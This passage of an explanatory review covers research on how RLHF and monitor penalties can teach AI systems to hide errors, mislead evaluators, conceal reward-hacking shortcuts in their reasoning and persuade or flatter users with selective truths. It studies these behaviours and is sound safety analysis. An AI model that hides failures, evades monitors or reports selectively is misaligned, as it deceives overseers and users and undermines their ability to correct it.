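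In another example, the log reports failures to install a package called NumPy but normally doesn't mention success. The AI can also turn on a long log that proves success, but the evaluator would prefer not to read it. If the installation works half the time, attempting it with the normal log is worth 3 on average, attempting it with the long log 2.5, and skipping it 1. If the evaluator takes silence as a sign of success 90% of the time, the AI learns to skip the installation, because the evaluator values a silent log at 5.5. If the evaluator does so only 10% of the time, the AI learns to attempt the installation with the long log. It never learns to attempt it with the normal log, because skipping NumPy produces the same silent log with no risk of a visible failure.

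An evaluator who knew exactly how the AI behaves and reasoned perfectly would give correct feedback on average, even without seeing anything. But training changes the AI's behaviour, so an accurate belief can become false. Suppose that when the evaluator made the comparisons, half of the logs that mentioned only the drivers really did come from runs with a hidden failure. RLHF then produces an AI that always tries CUDA and hides its errors, and after that every such log comes from a run with a hidden failure.

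Lang and colleagues suggest mixing ratings that are easy to collect with some that are harder to collect, from evaluators who see everything. An illustrative calculation, which assumes that the AI learns from the average rating, shows how this could help in the CUDA example. With 50% suspicion and CUDA working half the time, the evaluator would have to investigate more than two thirds of the silent logs to make hiding unattractive. With 80% suspicion, investigating one in six would be enough. Investigation can also protect an honest AI. When CUDA works 10% of the time and suspicion is 90%, investigating just over 35% of silent logs would teach the AI to stop after installing the drivers.

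### What the feedback cannot reveal

Training could instead take the evaluator's limited view into account. If developers knew B, they could look for values G that explain the ratings, given what the evaluator believed when making them. Lang and colleagues prove that even with unlimited comparisons this identifies G only up to

G(h) + D(h) + c.

The constant c is harmless, because it raises the value of every history equally. D is any change in values that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, for every observation:

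Σ B(h|o) D(h) = 0.

D must also be a change that some assignment of rewards to individual states could produce. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such changes the ambiguity. The ratings determine the average value of histories that the evaluator can't tell apart, but not necessarily the value of each history.

This matters in the CUDA example because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the AI was set to hide errors. Suppose the evaluator thinks the two settings are equally likely, and a success is really worth 10 under both. Values of 30 with error-hiding on and −10 with it off also average 10, so they would produce the same ratings. An AI that learned those values would always hide errors, even if its developers had modelled the evaluator's beliefs perfectly.

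In the NumPy example, the ambiguity disappears. The evaluator can't distinguish a quiet success from a skipped installation, but the states in a skipped installation also occur in other histories that the evaluator sees clearly. We can work out the value of skipping from those histories, and then the value of success from the ratings of silent logs.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated evaluator in four versions of these examples. With standard RLHF, the AI chose the wrong plan every time. When training took the evaluator's beliefs into account, it chose the right plan in three versions, but in the fourth it still hid CUDA errors because of the ambiguity. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, since the theory predicted ambiguity there too.

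Developers would know B only approximately at best. Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in B leads to only a small error in the inferred values. Correcting for beliefs can make things worse when there is ambiguity. In one of their examples, some values that fit the ratings lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF would.

### Correcting feedback with a model of the evaluator's beliefs

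No one forms a probability for every possible history of a complex task. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore assume that people think in features, such as whether a program is simple or contains a security flaw. Their model has three parts:

- λ(h), the strength of each feature in what the AI actually did;
- ε(o), the strength of each feature that the evaluator believes is there;
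- R, the value that the evaluator places on each feature.

The true value of a history is the sum of its features' actual strengths, each multiplied by that feature's value. The evaluator's rating is the same sum, but uses the strengths the evaluator believes the features have. This allows for an evaluator who sees everything but misunderstands it, as someone might with a long mathematical proof.

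The correction treats a rating as evidence about the behavior the evaluator believed they saw. In an early RLHF experiment, an AI was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball and appeared to be grasping it. If the developers know that an evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can treat the approval as evidence that grasping is good and stop rewarding the AI for merely appearing to grasp it.

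Lang and Forré give an example in which an evaluator rates code samples but misses a vulnerability in one of them. If the evaluator notices no vulnerabilities in the other samples either, the ratings don't show how bad vulnerabilities are, and would fit equally well with values that treat vulnerabilities as desirable. Adding one sample with a vulnerability that the evaluator does notice removes the ambiguity.

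Suppose the evaluator values valid code at 3 and a vulnerability at −5. They rate one sample 3 because they miss its vulnerability, and another −2 because they spot the vulnerability. Developers who know what the evaluator believed about each sample can infer the −5 from the difference and correct the first rating to −2, so that the evaluator's mistake doesn't distort the training.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity. This holds whenever the features of everything the AI could do are weighted combinations of the features the evaluator perceived in the rated samples. So the samples must make the evaluator think about every feature that matters, but the evaluator needn't judge each sample correctly. Prior knowledge about the evaluator's values can make up for missing samples.

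Developers can't write down a person's features and beliefs exactly, so Lang and Forré ask when a substitute model is good enough. A substitute covers the true model if, for any values the person might hold, some setting of the substitute's own values gives every history the same worth and every observation the same rating as the true model does. If the substitute is also complete, any setting that reproduces the person's ratings gives the correct value for everything the AI could do, so the developers wouldn't need to know the true model.

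One way to ensure coverage is with a linear translation from the substitute's features to the person's. The same translation must convert the substitute's account of what happened into the person's features, and its account of the person's beliefs into their actual beliefs. A substitute that describes the code accurately but doesn't represent the evaluator's blind spots would fail the second requirement.

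A more detailed substitute for the person's model is more likely to cover it, but can leave more ambiguity. Suppose an evaluator thinks of security as one feature, while the substitute separates memory safety from input checking. The substitute can represent the evaluator by giving both properties the same value. But if every rated program has both properties or neither, we can infer only their total value from the ratings. Values of 4 and 0 fit the ratings as well as 2 and 2, but they give different values to a program with only one of the properties. A more detailed model therefore requires more varied feedback.

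Lang and Forré propose that adapted foundation models (large AI models trained on broad data) could supply the substitute. They draw on research into sparse autoencoders, tools that linearly translate a language model's internal activity into features people can interpret. That research makes it plausible that a model's representation contains human concepts, but it gives less reason to expect the model to predict which vulnerabilities a tired reviewer will miss.

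The proposal is preliminary, and coverage would be hard to check because no one has a full list of the evaluator's features. A substitute must reproduce the ratings to be correct, but it could do so and still be wrong about behaviour no one has rated, partly because the evaluator's goals and errors are hard to separate. If the substitute missed one of the evaluator's blind spots, training would continue to reward the AI for exploiting it.

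### A study of human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how RLHF affected people's ability to judge an AI's work. They used language models with about 7 billion parameters, which was small even then. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs to solve difficult coding problems.

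For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on judgments of answers and arguments that people made without a time limit, and the other on general user preferences from the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded passing each program's two simplest tests. This imitated the evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

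Wen and colleagues sampled 250 problems for each task. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could write and run tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. The false-positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, counting only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

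| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | False-positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward, readers did worse than chance. Random error alone would leave them right at least half the time on a two-way choice, so the training had led readers to systematically false beliefs.

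After RLHF, readers still used the full three minutes, and students spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain the decline in evaluators' accuracy. A few gullible people can't account for it either, because 71% to 90% of evaluators made more errors, depending on the setting. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, it became more accurate, and its mistakes misled people far less often.

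The question-answering model learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on tests, which the code often passed. One of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

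Approval and overestimation rose together, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. However, the evaluators had all the material in front of them, so their errors came from a lack of time or skill. Lang and Forré's version of the model fits this case better because it allows for people who misread what they can see.

Wen and colleagues also tested a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal activity. Their probe did little better than chance on the programs from ordinary RLHF, although a similar one had been nearly perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. The experiment didn't vary the evaluators' skill or time limits, so it can't show how much more skill or time would help.

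### Training against a monitor

The 2024 experiment did not require the AI to think about its evaluators, but later models sometimes do so in their written reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published an example in which a model had been told not to use code for intermediate steps. The model considered whether anyone would know, decided that its code would be visible, and complied. In another example, a model given an impossible coding task considered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its answer and what they would catch. These models had beliefs about what an overseer could see, and in the first example the model's belief determined what it did.

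*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses the incentive behind such reasoning. An agent earns reward for completing a task and loses reward when an imperfect monitor detects that it broke a safety rule. If breaking the rule still increases reward on average, training can favour agents that treat safety rules as obstacles to get around. Suppose, for illustration, that a violation adds 10 to the reward and detection subtracts 30. Breaking the rule then lowers reward by 5 on average if the monitor catches half of all violations, but raises it by 4 if the agent learns to avoid detection four times in five.

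More training can make the agent less safe, because it gets better at evading the monitor. Baum concludes that improving the monitor helps but leads to a contest in which even one loss for the overseers may be unacceptable. Separate training in good behaviour may not be enough either, since an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart may learn to follow the rules in only one.

Google analysed a small existing training run to estimate what happens when a penalty for reward hacking also applies to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task as intended. The run did not contribute to any production model. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

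During the run, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but the model did not take fewer shortcuts. Features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features reflect the number of shortcuts, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned fell by only about 10%. Most of the 61% drop would then come from the model writing less about its shortcuts, often while still mentioning them.

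In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention them less. It doesn't establish that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, which ordinary training might also have produced.

The result resembles deceptive inflation, because what the penalty measured improved while the behaviour it was meant to prevent became more common. A monitor that took no mention of shortcuts as a sign of honest work would have overestimated the model, just as the trusting evaluator misread the silent CUDA log. But the concealment was only partial, since the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end. Lang and colleagues' theorem describes only the end point of training with unlimited data, so it doesn't predict how fast a model would reach it.

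The run differs from the theory in two other ways. It used a penalty on text, so it doesn't test whether people's ratings follow from their beliefs through logit choice. The penalty also applied to text that the model wrote, whereas Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state of the world. They leave out AIs that report on their own actions, and expect such reports to add another problem.

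A model's reasoning is more useful as evidence if developers do not penalise what the model writes there, but evaluators could still put indirect pressure on it if they read the reasoning and then gave the answers lower ratings. An overseer therefore needs some evidence that never affects the AI's reward to tell whether training has taught the AI to conceal things.

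## A user who forms beliefs from what an AI adviser says

People also ask AI systems for advice and act on it themselves. The AI is then a sender of information, and the human is a receiver who updates a belief and chooses an action. An adviser whose objective favours a particular action can often get the human to take it without lying, even if the human reasons perfectly and knows the adviser's objective.

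### How a truthful adviser wins approval for unsafe projects

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) sets out the standard model. The sender first chooses a signal, a rule giving the probability of each message in each state of the world. The receiver knows this rule, sees the message, updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule and acts. In the paper's example, a prosecutor chooses what investigation to run and must report its full outcome to a judge.

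A constructed example applies their numbers to an AI that wants a human to approve a project, whether or not it is safe. The project is safe with probability 0.3. Approving it is worth 1 to the human if it is safe and −1 if it isn't, and rejecting it is worth 0. The human therefore approves if they believe the project is safe with probability 0.5 or more. (As in the original, a receiver who is indifferent does what the sender wants.)

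Without advice, the human rejects everything. If the AI always revealed the truth, the human would approve 30% of the time. The AI does best with a test that passes every safe project and three in seven unsafe ones. Projects then pass with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and a pass raises the human's belief that the project is safe to 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, which is just enough for approval. The human approves 60% of projects, and half of those are unsafe.

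The human knows exactly how the test works and still can't do better than follow the advice. But they gain nothing from it, because their average payoff is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, the same as with no adviser. With the full truth, their average payoff would have been 0.3.

Bayes' rule requires only that the human's possible beliefs average out to the starting belief, here 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that for any set of beliefs that meets this condition, some signal produces it. To find the sender's best result, they plot the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief and draw the lowest concave curve that never falls below the plot. In the example, the payoff jumps from 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5. The curve rises in a straight line to that point, so its height at the starting belief of 0.3 is 0.6.

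The model assumes that the AI can't hide or alter a result, and that the human knows the rule the AI follows. Training gives a deployed AI fairly stable habits, which are somewhat like a rule, but few users know what those habits are.

### Receivers with the wrong starting belief

In *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, Alonso and Câmara study a receiver whose starting belief differs from the sender's. In the constructed example, the true probability that a project is safe is still 0.3, but a human who starts out believing it is p will accept a test that passes a share p/(1 − p) of the unsafe projects.

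| Human's starting belief | Unsafe projects that pass | Approvals | Unsafe share of approvals | Human's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 18% | 42% | 29% | 0.18 |
| 0.30 (correct) | 43% | 60% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.45 | 82% | 87% | 66% | −0.27 |

The overconfident human would be better off with no adviser. The overly suspicious human does better than the human with accurate beliefs, because the AI has to offer stronger evidence. As in Heller and Winter's games, a fixed bias can work like a commitment if the other player knows about it. If the AI designed its test for a human with a starting belief of 0.45 but the human actually started at 0.3, a pass would raise their belief only to 0.34, and they would reject everything.

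### Receivers who update wrongly

*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) extends the model to people who misread evidence. For many kinds of error, the receiver's belief is a fixed distortion, D(ν), of the belief ν that Bayes' rule would give. The sender can then solve the problem as before, using its payoff at D(ν) in place of its payoff at ν.

The worst receiver for a sender is a stubborn one who never updates, and the best is a gullible one who adopts any suggested belief. Between these extremes, De Clippel and Zhang prove that if two updating rules have distortions that can be inverted, neither is better for the sender in every situation. This includes Bayes' rule, so correct reasoning doesn't always protect the receiver best.

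In two constructed variants of the project example, errors have opposite effects. Suppose the human neglects the base rate and judges every test as if safe and unsafe projects were equally common. A test that passes everything then leaves the human believing that each project has a 0.5 probability of being safe, so they approve every project. The AI needs no evidence to get this result, and the human's average payoff is −0.4.

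Suppose the human updates too little, ending at a weighted average of the correct belief and the starting belief of 0.3. If the starting belief gets 20% of the weight, the AI must raise the correct belief to 0.55, and the human's payoff rises from 0 to 0.05. If it gets 70%, the AI must reveal almost everything, and the payoff is 0.29. But above about 71%, no evidence can persuade the human, so they reject even projects that are certainly safe and get 0.

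### Noise that limits the sender

*Rationality-Robust Information Design* (Feng, Ho and Tang, 2022) studies a receiver (here, the human) who updates beliefs correctly but makes a logit choice between two actions. If the sender (the AI) cares only about which action the human takes, it should reveal more to a less rational human. A noisy human whose belief is exactly at the threshold between the two actions takes the one the AI prefers only half the time, so the AI gains by raising the belief further.

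The next table gives the AI's best test for the project example at several values of β. The figures are constructed.

| Human's β | Unsafe projects that pass | Belief after a pass | Approvals | Human's payoff | Payoff without the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0.74 | 41% | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| 5 | 21% | 0.68 | 38% | 0.13 | −0.05 |
| 20 | 31% | 0.58 | 50% | 0.08 | 0 |
| Perfectly rational | 43% | 0.50 | 60% | 0 | 0 |

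With this adviser, the human with β = 5 does better than the perfect reasoner. The benefit comes entirely from how the AI responds to the noise. If the AI used the test designed for a perfect reasoner, this human would get about 0.

A perfect reasoner could do better still by committing to a stricter standard of evidence. If the human had to reject any project they believed less than 90% likely to be safe, the AI could pass only 5% of the unsafe ones, and the human's payoff would be 0.27. Like the fixed checking rate in the inspection game, the standard works only if the human can't relax it when a borderline case comes up.

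The AI also doesn't need to know β precisely. Feng and colleagues prove that if a sender cares only about the action, a test designed for a perfect reasoner can get it at least half of its best possible payoff at any β, as long as the test fully reveals the states it doesn't pool into the favourable message. If the sender's payoff also depends on the state of the world, no single test guarantees any fixed share of the best possible payoff at every β.

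### An adviser that only wants to seem helpful

*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) proposes modelling AI as a player with its own information and preferences. Those preferences depend on the state of the world and the transcript of the conversation, but not on what the user later does. This setup resembles training an AI on ratings that users give before they find out how well the advice worked.

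In their numerical example, a user chooses between product A, worth 0, and product B, which has two features. Each feature is good or bad with equal probability. Product B is worth 2 if both are good and −1 otherwise. The AI knows both features but can report only one, and it must tell the truth. Its reward is how much the report seems to improve the user's decision, calculated as if the other feature were still equally likely to be good or bad.

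The AI gains nothing by reporting a bad feature, because the user was going to choose A anyway. It gains ½ by reporting a good one, because B then appears to be worth ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = ½. The AI therefore reports a good feature whenever there is one. A rational user who hears of a good feature can infer only that the features aren't both bad. B is then worth ⅓ × 2 − ⅔ × 1 = 0, so the AI's advice has no value even though the AI never says anything false.

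The problem is how the AI chooses what to report. An AI that picked a feature at random would be worth 0.25 to this user on average. An AI that reported a bad feature whenever there was one would be worth 0.5, as much as knowing both features.

### Repeated conversation with a sycophantic chatbot

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to validate what users say. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model how it could lead someone to great confidence in a false belief over a long conversation. The question has two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and each round has four steps:

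1. The user voices an opinion, drawn at random from their current belief. A user who is 70% sure of something asserts it 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately sees two facts. Each points to the true answer with probability 3/5.
3. With probability π, the chatbot makes whatever claim best supports the user's opinion, true or not. Otherwise it reports one of the facts at random.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule. A naive user assumes that the chatbot is always impartial.

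The chatbot is not designed to promote a particular view, so any drift towards a false belief comes from the feedback between it and the user. Chandra and colleagues started users at 50% confidence and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted the conversations in which the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer at any point.

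An impartial chatbot almost never misled users, but a fully sycophantic one misled them half the time, because it amplified whichever opinion the user happened to voice early on. Even a low level of sycophancy (π = 0.1) raised the rate significantly. A chatbot that made random false claims also misled users, but less often than a sycophantic one at every level of π above zero.

Chandra and colleagues then limited the chatbot to true statements, so it could only choose which of the two facts to report. This lowered the rate of false certainty, but the rate still rose with π, and the rise was significant from π = 0.1.

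A calculation made for this reference shows why. If the user voices the false answer, a fully sycophantic chatbot can find a true fact that supports it 64% of the time. If the user voices the true answer, the chatbot has to report a fact against that answer only 16% of the time. An undecided user therefore hears misleading facts 40% of the time, exactly as with an impartial chatbot. But once the user is more than 71% sure of the false answer, most of the facts they hear support it. In a conversation of unlimited length, the user has about a 15% chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in the false answer, compared with less than 1% with an impartial chatbot.

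**A user who knows about sycophancy.** An informed user knows how the chatbot chooses its claims but not the value of π, which the user estimates during the conversation. Informed users became falsely certain much less often than uninformed ones. Their rate of false certainty was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. The rate fell when π was 0.6 or higher, because strong sycophancy is easy to detect.

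When the chatbot was truthful and the user informed, the rate was again lower than for naive users, but it rose with π and was significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2. The truthful chatbot misled informed users more often than the one that could lie did. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selective truth is harder to detect statistically than invention.

The remaining risk is small in this model. Bayes' rule guarantees that a user who starts at even odds and understands the chatbot correctly will reach 99-to-1 odds in favour of a falsehood at most one time in 99, averaged over the values of π the user thought possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a very small increase matters when a billion people use chatbots. The informed user is also an ideal case, because the chatbot in the model chooses claims to please a naive user and doesn't adapt to a suspicious one.

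### Does sycophancy mislead real people?

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reach a similar conclusion with a simpler model and test it on people. In their model, a chatbot generates examples as if the user's current hypothesis were true, and the user treats these examples as independent evidence. They prove that beliefs, averaged over the hypotheses users might propose, end up exactly where they began. Each user, however, becomes more confident.

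In the experiment, 557 people tried to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 over three rounds with a chatbot. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Among people who saw random sequences that fitted the rule, 29.5% found it, compared with 8.4% when the chatbot chose sequences to confirm their guesses and 5.9% when GPT-5.1 had no instructions about how to choose. The unmodified chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as the deliberately sycophantic one did.

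The difference between 29.5% and 5.9% is large, but it came from an exploratory comparison, and more people in the random group dropped out before giving a final confidence rating. The result supports the model's central mechanism, since people seem not to have accounted for how the chatbot selected its examples. Participants spent only a few minutes on a number puzzle, so the experiment can't establish how often conversations lead to delusions.

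Real sycophancy also involves more than selecting evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages in the logs it analysed. Neither model includes such flattery, or users who prefer some beliefs to others, as in Hyland's account of motivated belief. Flattery and these preferences would probably both make the spiral worse.

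### Large experiments on persuasion

Some chatbots try to change a user's mind. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

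Of eight strategies, telling the model to use facts and evidence was the most persuasive. It moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

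Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% otherwise. The most persuasive combination of conditions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of its claims were inaccurate. However, the falsehoods were probably a by-product rather than a cause of the persuasiveness, because instructing a model to invent information didn't make it significantly more persuasive.

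*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters who had prepared in advance and could earn cash bonuses. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

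These results cast doubt on the assumption that the receiver knows how the sender selects its messages. Longer lists of points persuaded people more, although a user who knew that an AI would argue for one side whatever the truth should learn little from a long list. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that it had lied or made things up. Real users therefore look more like Chandra and colleagues' naive user, who counts each claim as fresh evidence, than like their informed one.

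The results also suggest that a more capable adviser can gain more influence by producing more claims than the human has time to examine, without choosing better arguments or having a higher β. But the experiments measured opinions on policy, which often have no correct answer, so they don't show how much the advice harmed people's decisions.

### Users who can check other sources

All these models leave out a real user's ability to look things up or ask someone else. Matysková and Montes (2021) add this option in *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*. After hearing from the sender, the receiver can gather more information, but doing so lowers their payoff by an amount that depends on how much the information changes their beliefs, as in rational inattention.

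They prove that there is always an equilibrium in which the receiver never checks, because the sender can supply in advance whatever the receiver would have learned by checking. The option to check still changes what the sender reveals. In the project example, where λ is the payoff the human gives up per unit of information, the AI must raise the human's belief that a project is safe to 1/(1 + exp(−1/λ)) to keep them from checking. At λ = 5, this belief is 0.55, and 45% of approved projects are unsafe. At λ = 0.5, it is 0.88, and only 12% are unsafe. Lowering λ from 5 to 0.5 raises the human's payoff from 0.05 to 0.26, even though they never check.

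Making advice easier to check never hurts the human when there are two states and two actions, but it can in more complex problems. Suppose the human and the AI agree on the direction of a decision, but the human would react more strongly to clear evidence than suits the AI's objective. The AI then keeps its advice vague to prevent an extreme choice. If checking becomes easier, the AI may make its advice even vaguer so that further research isn't worth the human's effort, which leaves the human knowing less.

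This protection also depends on the human knowing when a check is worthwhile. A user who wrongly thinks the AI is impartial sees less reason to look elsewhere. And a user can verify only what the adviser mentions. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026) likewise assumes that the receiver has nothing to verify if the sender provides no signal.

Chandra and colleagues' model has no outside sources, but a constructed extension gives an idea of their effect. Suppose a naive user reads one impartial fact elsewhere for every message from a truthful chatbot. If the chatbot is sycophantic 60% of the time, which is within the range that Chandra and colleagues cite for leading models, the evidence points towards the truth on average, however convinced the user is of the falsehood. Without the outside facts, it would point towards the falsehood once the user was more than 85% sure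 of it. If the chatbot is always sycophantic, the outside facts only raise this threshold from 71% to 92%.

This works only if the outside facts are impartial. Batista and Griffiths cite evidence that people word their searches to fit what they already suspect, for example searching for the health risks of caffeine instead of its health effects, and don't correct for the slant in what they find. A search engine that returns matching results does much the same as the truthful sycophant. For checking to help, someone other than the user may need to choose the source, or the source may need a reason to disagree, as a second AI with opposing aims would have.

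## An AI that must work out how its user errs

Most of the models so far give the AI a description of the human, such as a value of β or a known probability of error. A real assistant starts without one and has to learn it, largely by watching what people choose. This is difficult because a choice reflects both what a person wants and their mistakes in pursuing it.

### The same behaviour fits opposite preferences

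Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate a person's preferences from their biases. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and limits. The AI observes only the resulting policy, π = p(R). For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner maps R to π, because a planner can output π whatever R is.

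In a constructed example, a user checks an AI's work on easy tasks and trusts it on hard ones. At least four explanations fit.

| What the user wants | How the user chooses | What a helpful AI would do |
|---|---|---|
| To check everything | Well on easy tasks, badly on hard ones | Prompt them to check hard tasks |
| Exactly what they do | Perfectly | Leave them alone |
| The opposite of what they do | As badly as possible | Reverse both choices |
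| Nothing in particular | By habit | Anything |

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation wouldn't help. Asking the user isn't an easy solution either, because an answer is also behaviour that the AI has to interpret. People's judgments of their own values can also change with trivial details such as the order of the questions.

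The AI also has no safe policy, because whatever it does, some reward function would make it lose at least half as much as it possibly could. For instance, if one of two actions is worth 1 and the other −1, the largest possible loss is 2, and an AI that flips a coin loses 1 on average.

### Why simple explanations don't help

When many explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Every explanation must reproduce the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The last three explanations in the table need only this description and a few extra lines of code, such as "the user wants whatever they do", so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.

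The first explanation also has to specify where the user goes wrong and by how much, which probably makes it longer. In anchoring, for example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number change what people will pay for goods. A realistic planner would have to include the size of this effect for each person and product, and account for why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

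An AI that looked for short explanations of a user's behaviour also couldn't tell whether the user wanted an outcome or its exact opposite. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in a realistic explanation leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little code.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are longer, but they support this with informal arguments because nobody has a formal definition of a realistic explanation. The result about mirror images doesn't depend on the conjecture. Both claims require a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true explanation had the shortest code.

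People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone can't supply these assumptions, which they call normative assumptions. An AI needs some too, so its designers have to decide which to build in.

### A user who reasons well from a bad memory

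With strong enough assumptions, an AI can learn a lot about a user's errors very quickly. Zhu, Katt and Kaski, in *More Than Irrational*, model a user who reasons correctly from faulty memories. Someone who has forgotten where they last used their phone, for example, may sensibly search several places that look absurd to anyone who saw them put it down. The model has three steps:

1. A memory process, f_θ, turns what the user has seen and done into what they now remember. The number θ sets how severe the memory problem is.
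2. The user applies Bayes' rule to the remembered history, which gives a biased belief, b̃.
3. The user makes a logit choice between actions, based on the total reward they expect after each one, given b̃.

A memory can fade long after the event, so the user's belief has to be recalculated from the whole remembered history at each step. A fully rational agent would only need to update its previous belief.

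Zhu and colleagues tested the model in a version of the T-maze. The user starts in a hallway and sees only the nearby squares. An object in a room at the bottom matches the object at one of the two ends of the T, and reaching that end earns a reward that shrinks with time. At each step, the user forgets each stored sighting of the object with probability θ. A single sighting has a 22% chance of surviving three steps if θ is 0.4, and 3% if θ is 0.7.

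The simulated users learned to adapt to their own forgetfulness. With θ = 0, the user looked at the object once and went straight to the correct end. With θ = 0.4, the user looked several times before leaving. With θ = 0.7, the user sometimes forgot on the way and went back to look again. With θ = 1, looking was pointless, so the user skipped the room and guessed.

### Inferring the memory problem from the user's actions

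The AI watches these movements and estimates both θ and what the user currently remembers. An exact calculation quickly becomes impossible, because the number of possible memory histories grows with every step. Zhu and colleagues instead use a nested particle filter, where a particle is a guess with a weight attached. Each outer particle is a guess about θ and contains many inner particles, which are guesses about the user's present memory. After each action, the filter does the following:

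1. It simulates one more step of forgetting for every inner particle.
2. It works out what a user with that memory would believe, and how likely that user would have been to take the observed action.
3. It gives more weight to the inner particles that made the action likely, and more weight to values of θ whose inner particles did well overall.

In a constructed example, the AI thinks θ is equally likely to be 0 or 0.7, and then sees the user turn back towards the object. A user who remembers the object would do this 2% of the time, and one who has forgotten it 80% of the time. If θ is 0, the user remembers, so the action has a 2% chance. If θ is 0.7 and half the inner particles have lost the memory, the chance is 41%. The AI therefore raises its probability that θ is 0.7 from 50% to 95%. If θ is 0.7, the probability that the user has forgotten rises from 50% to 98%.

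In the tests, the true θ was one of eleven values from 0 to 1, and the AI watched the user for 100 steps. By the end, its average estimate was within 0.009 of the true value. The error had fallen by 90% after 45 steps, and most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, or two to three trips through the maze. In one run with a true value of 0.4, 0.6 also seemed plausible at first, because users with different memories can behave alike for a while.

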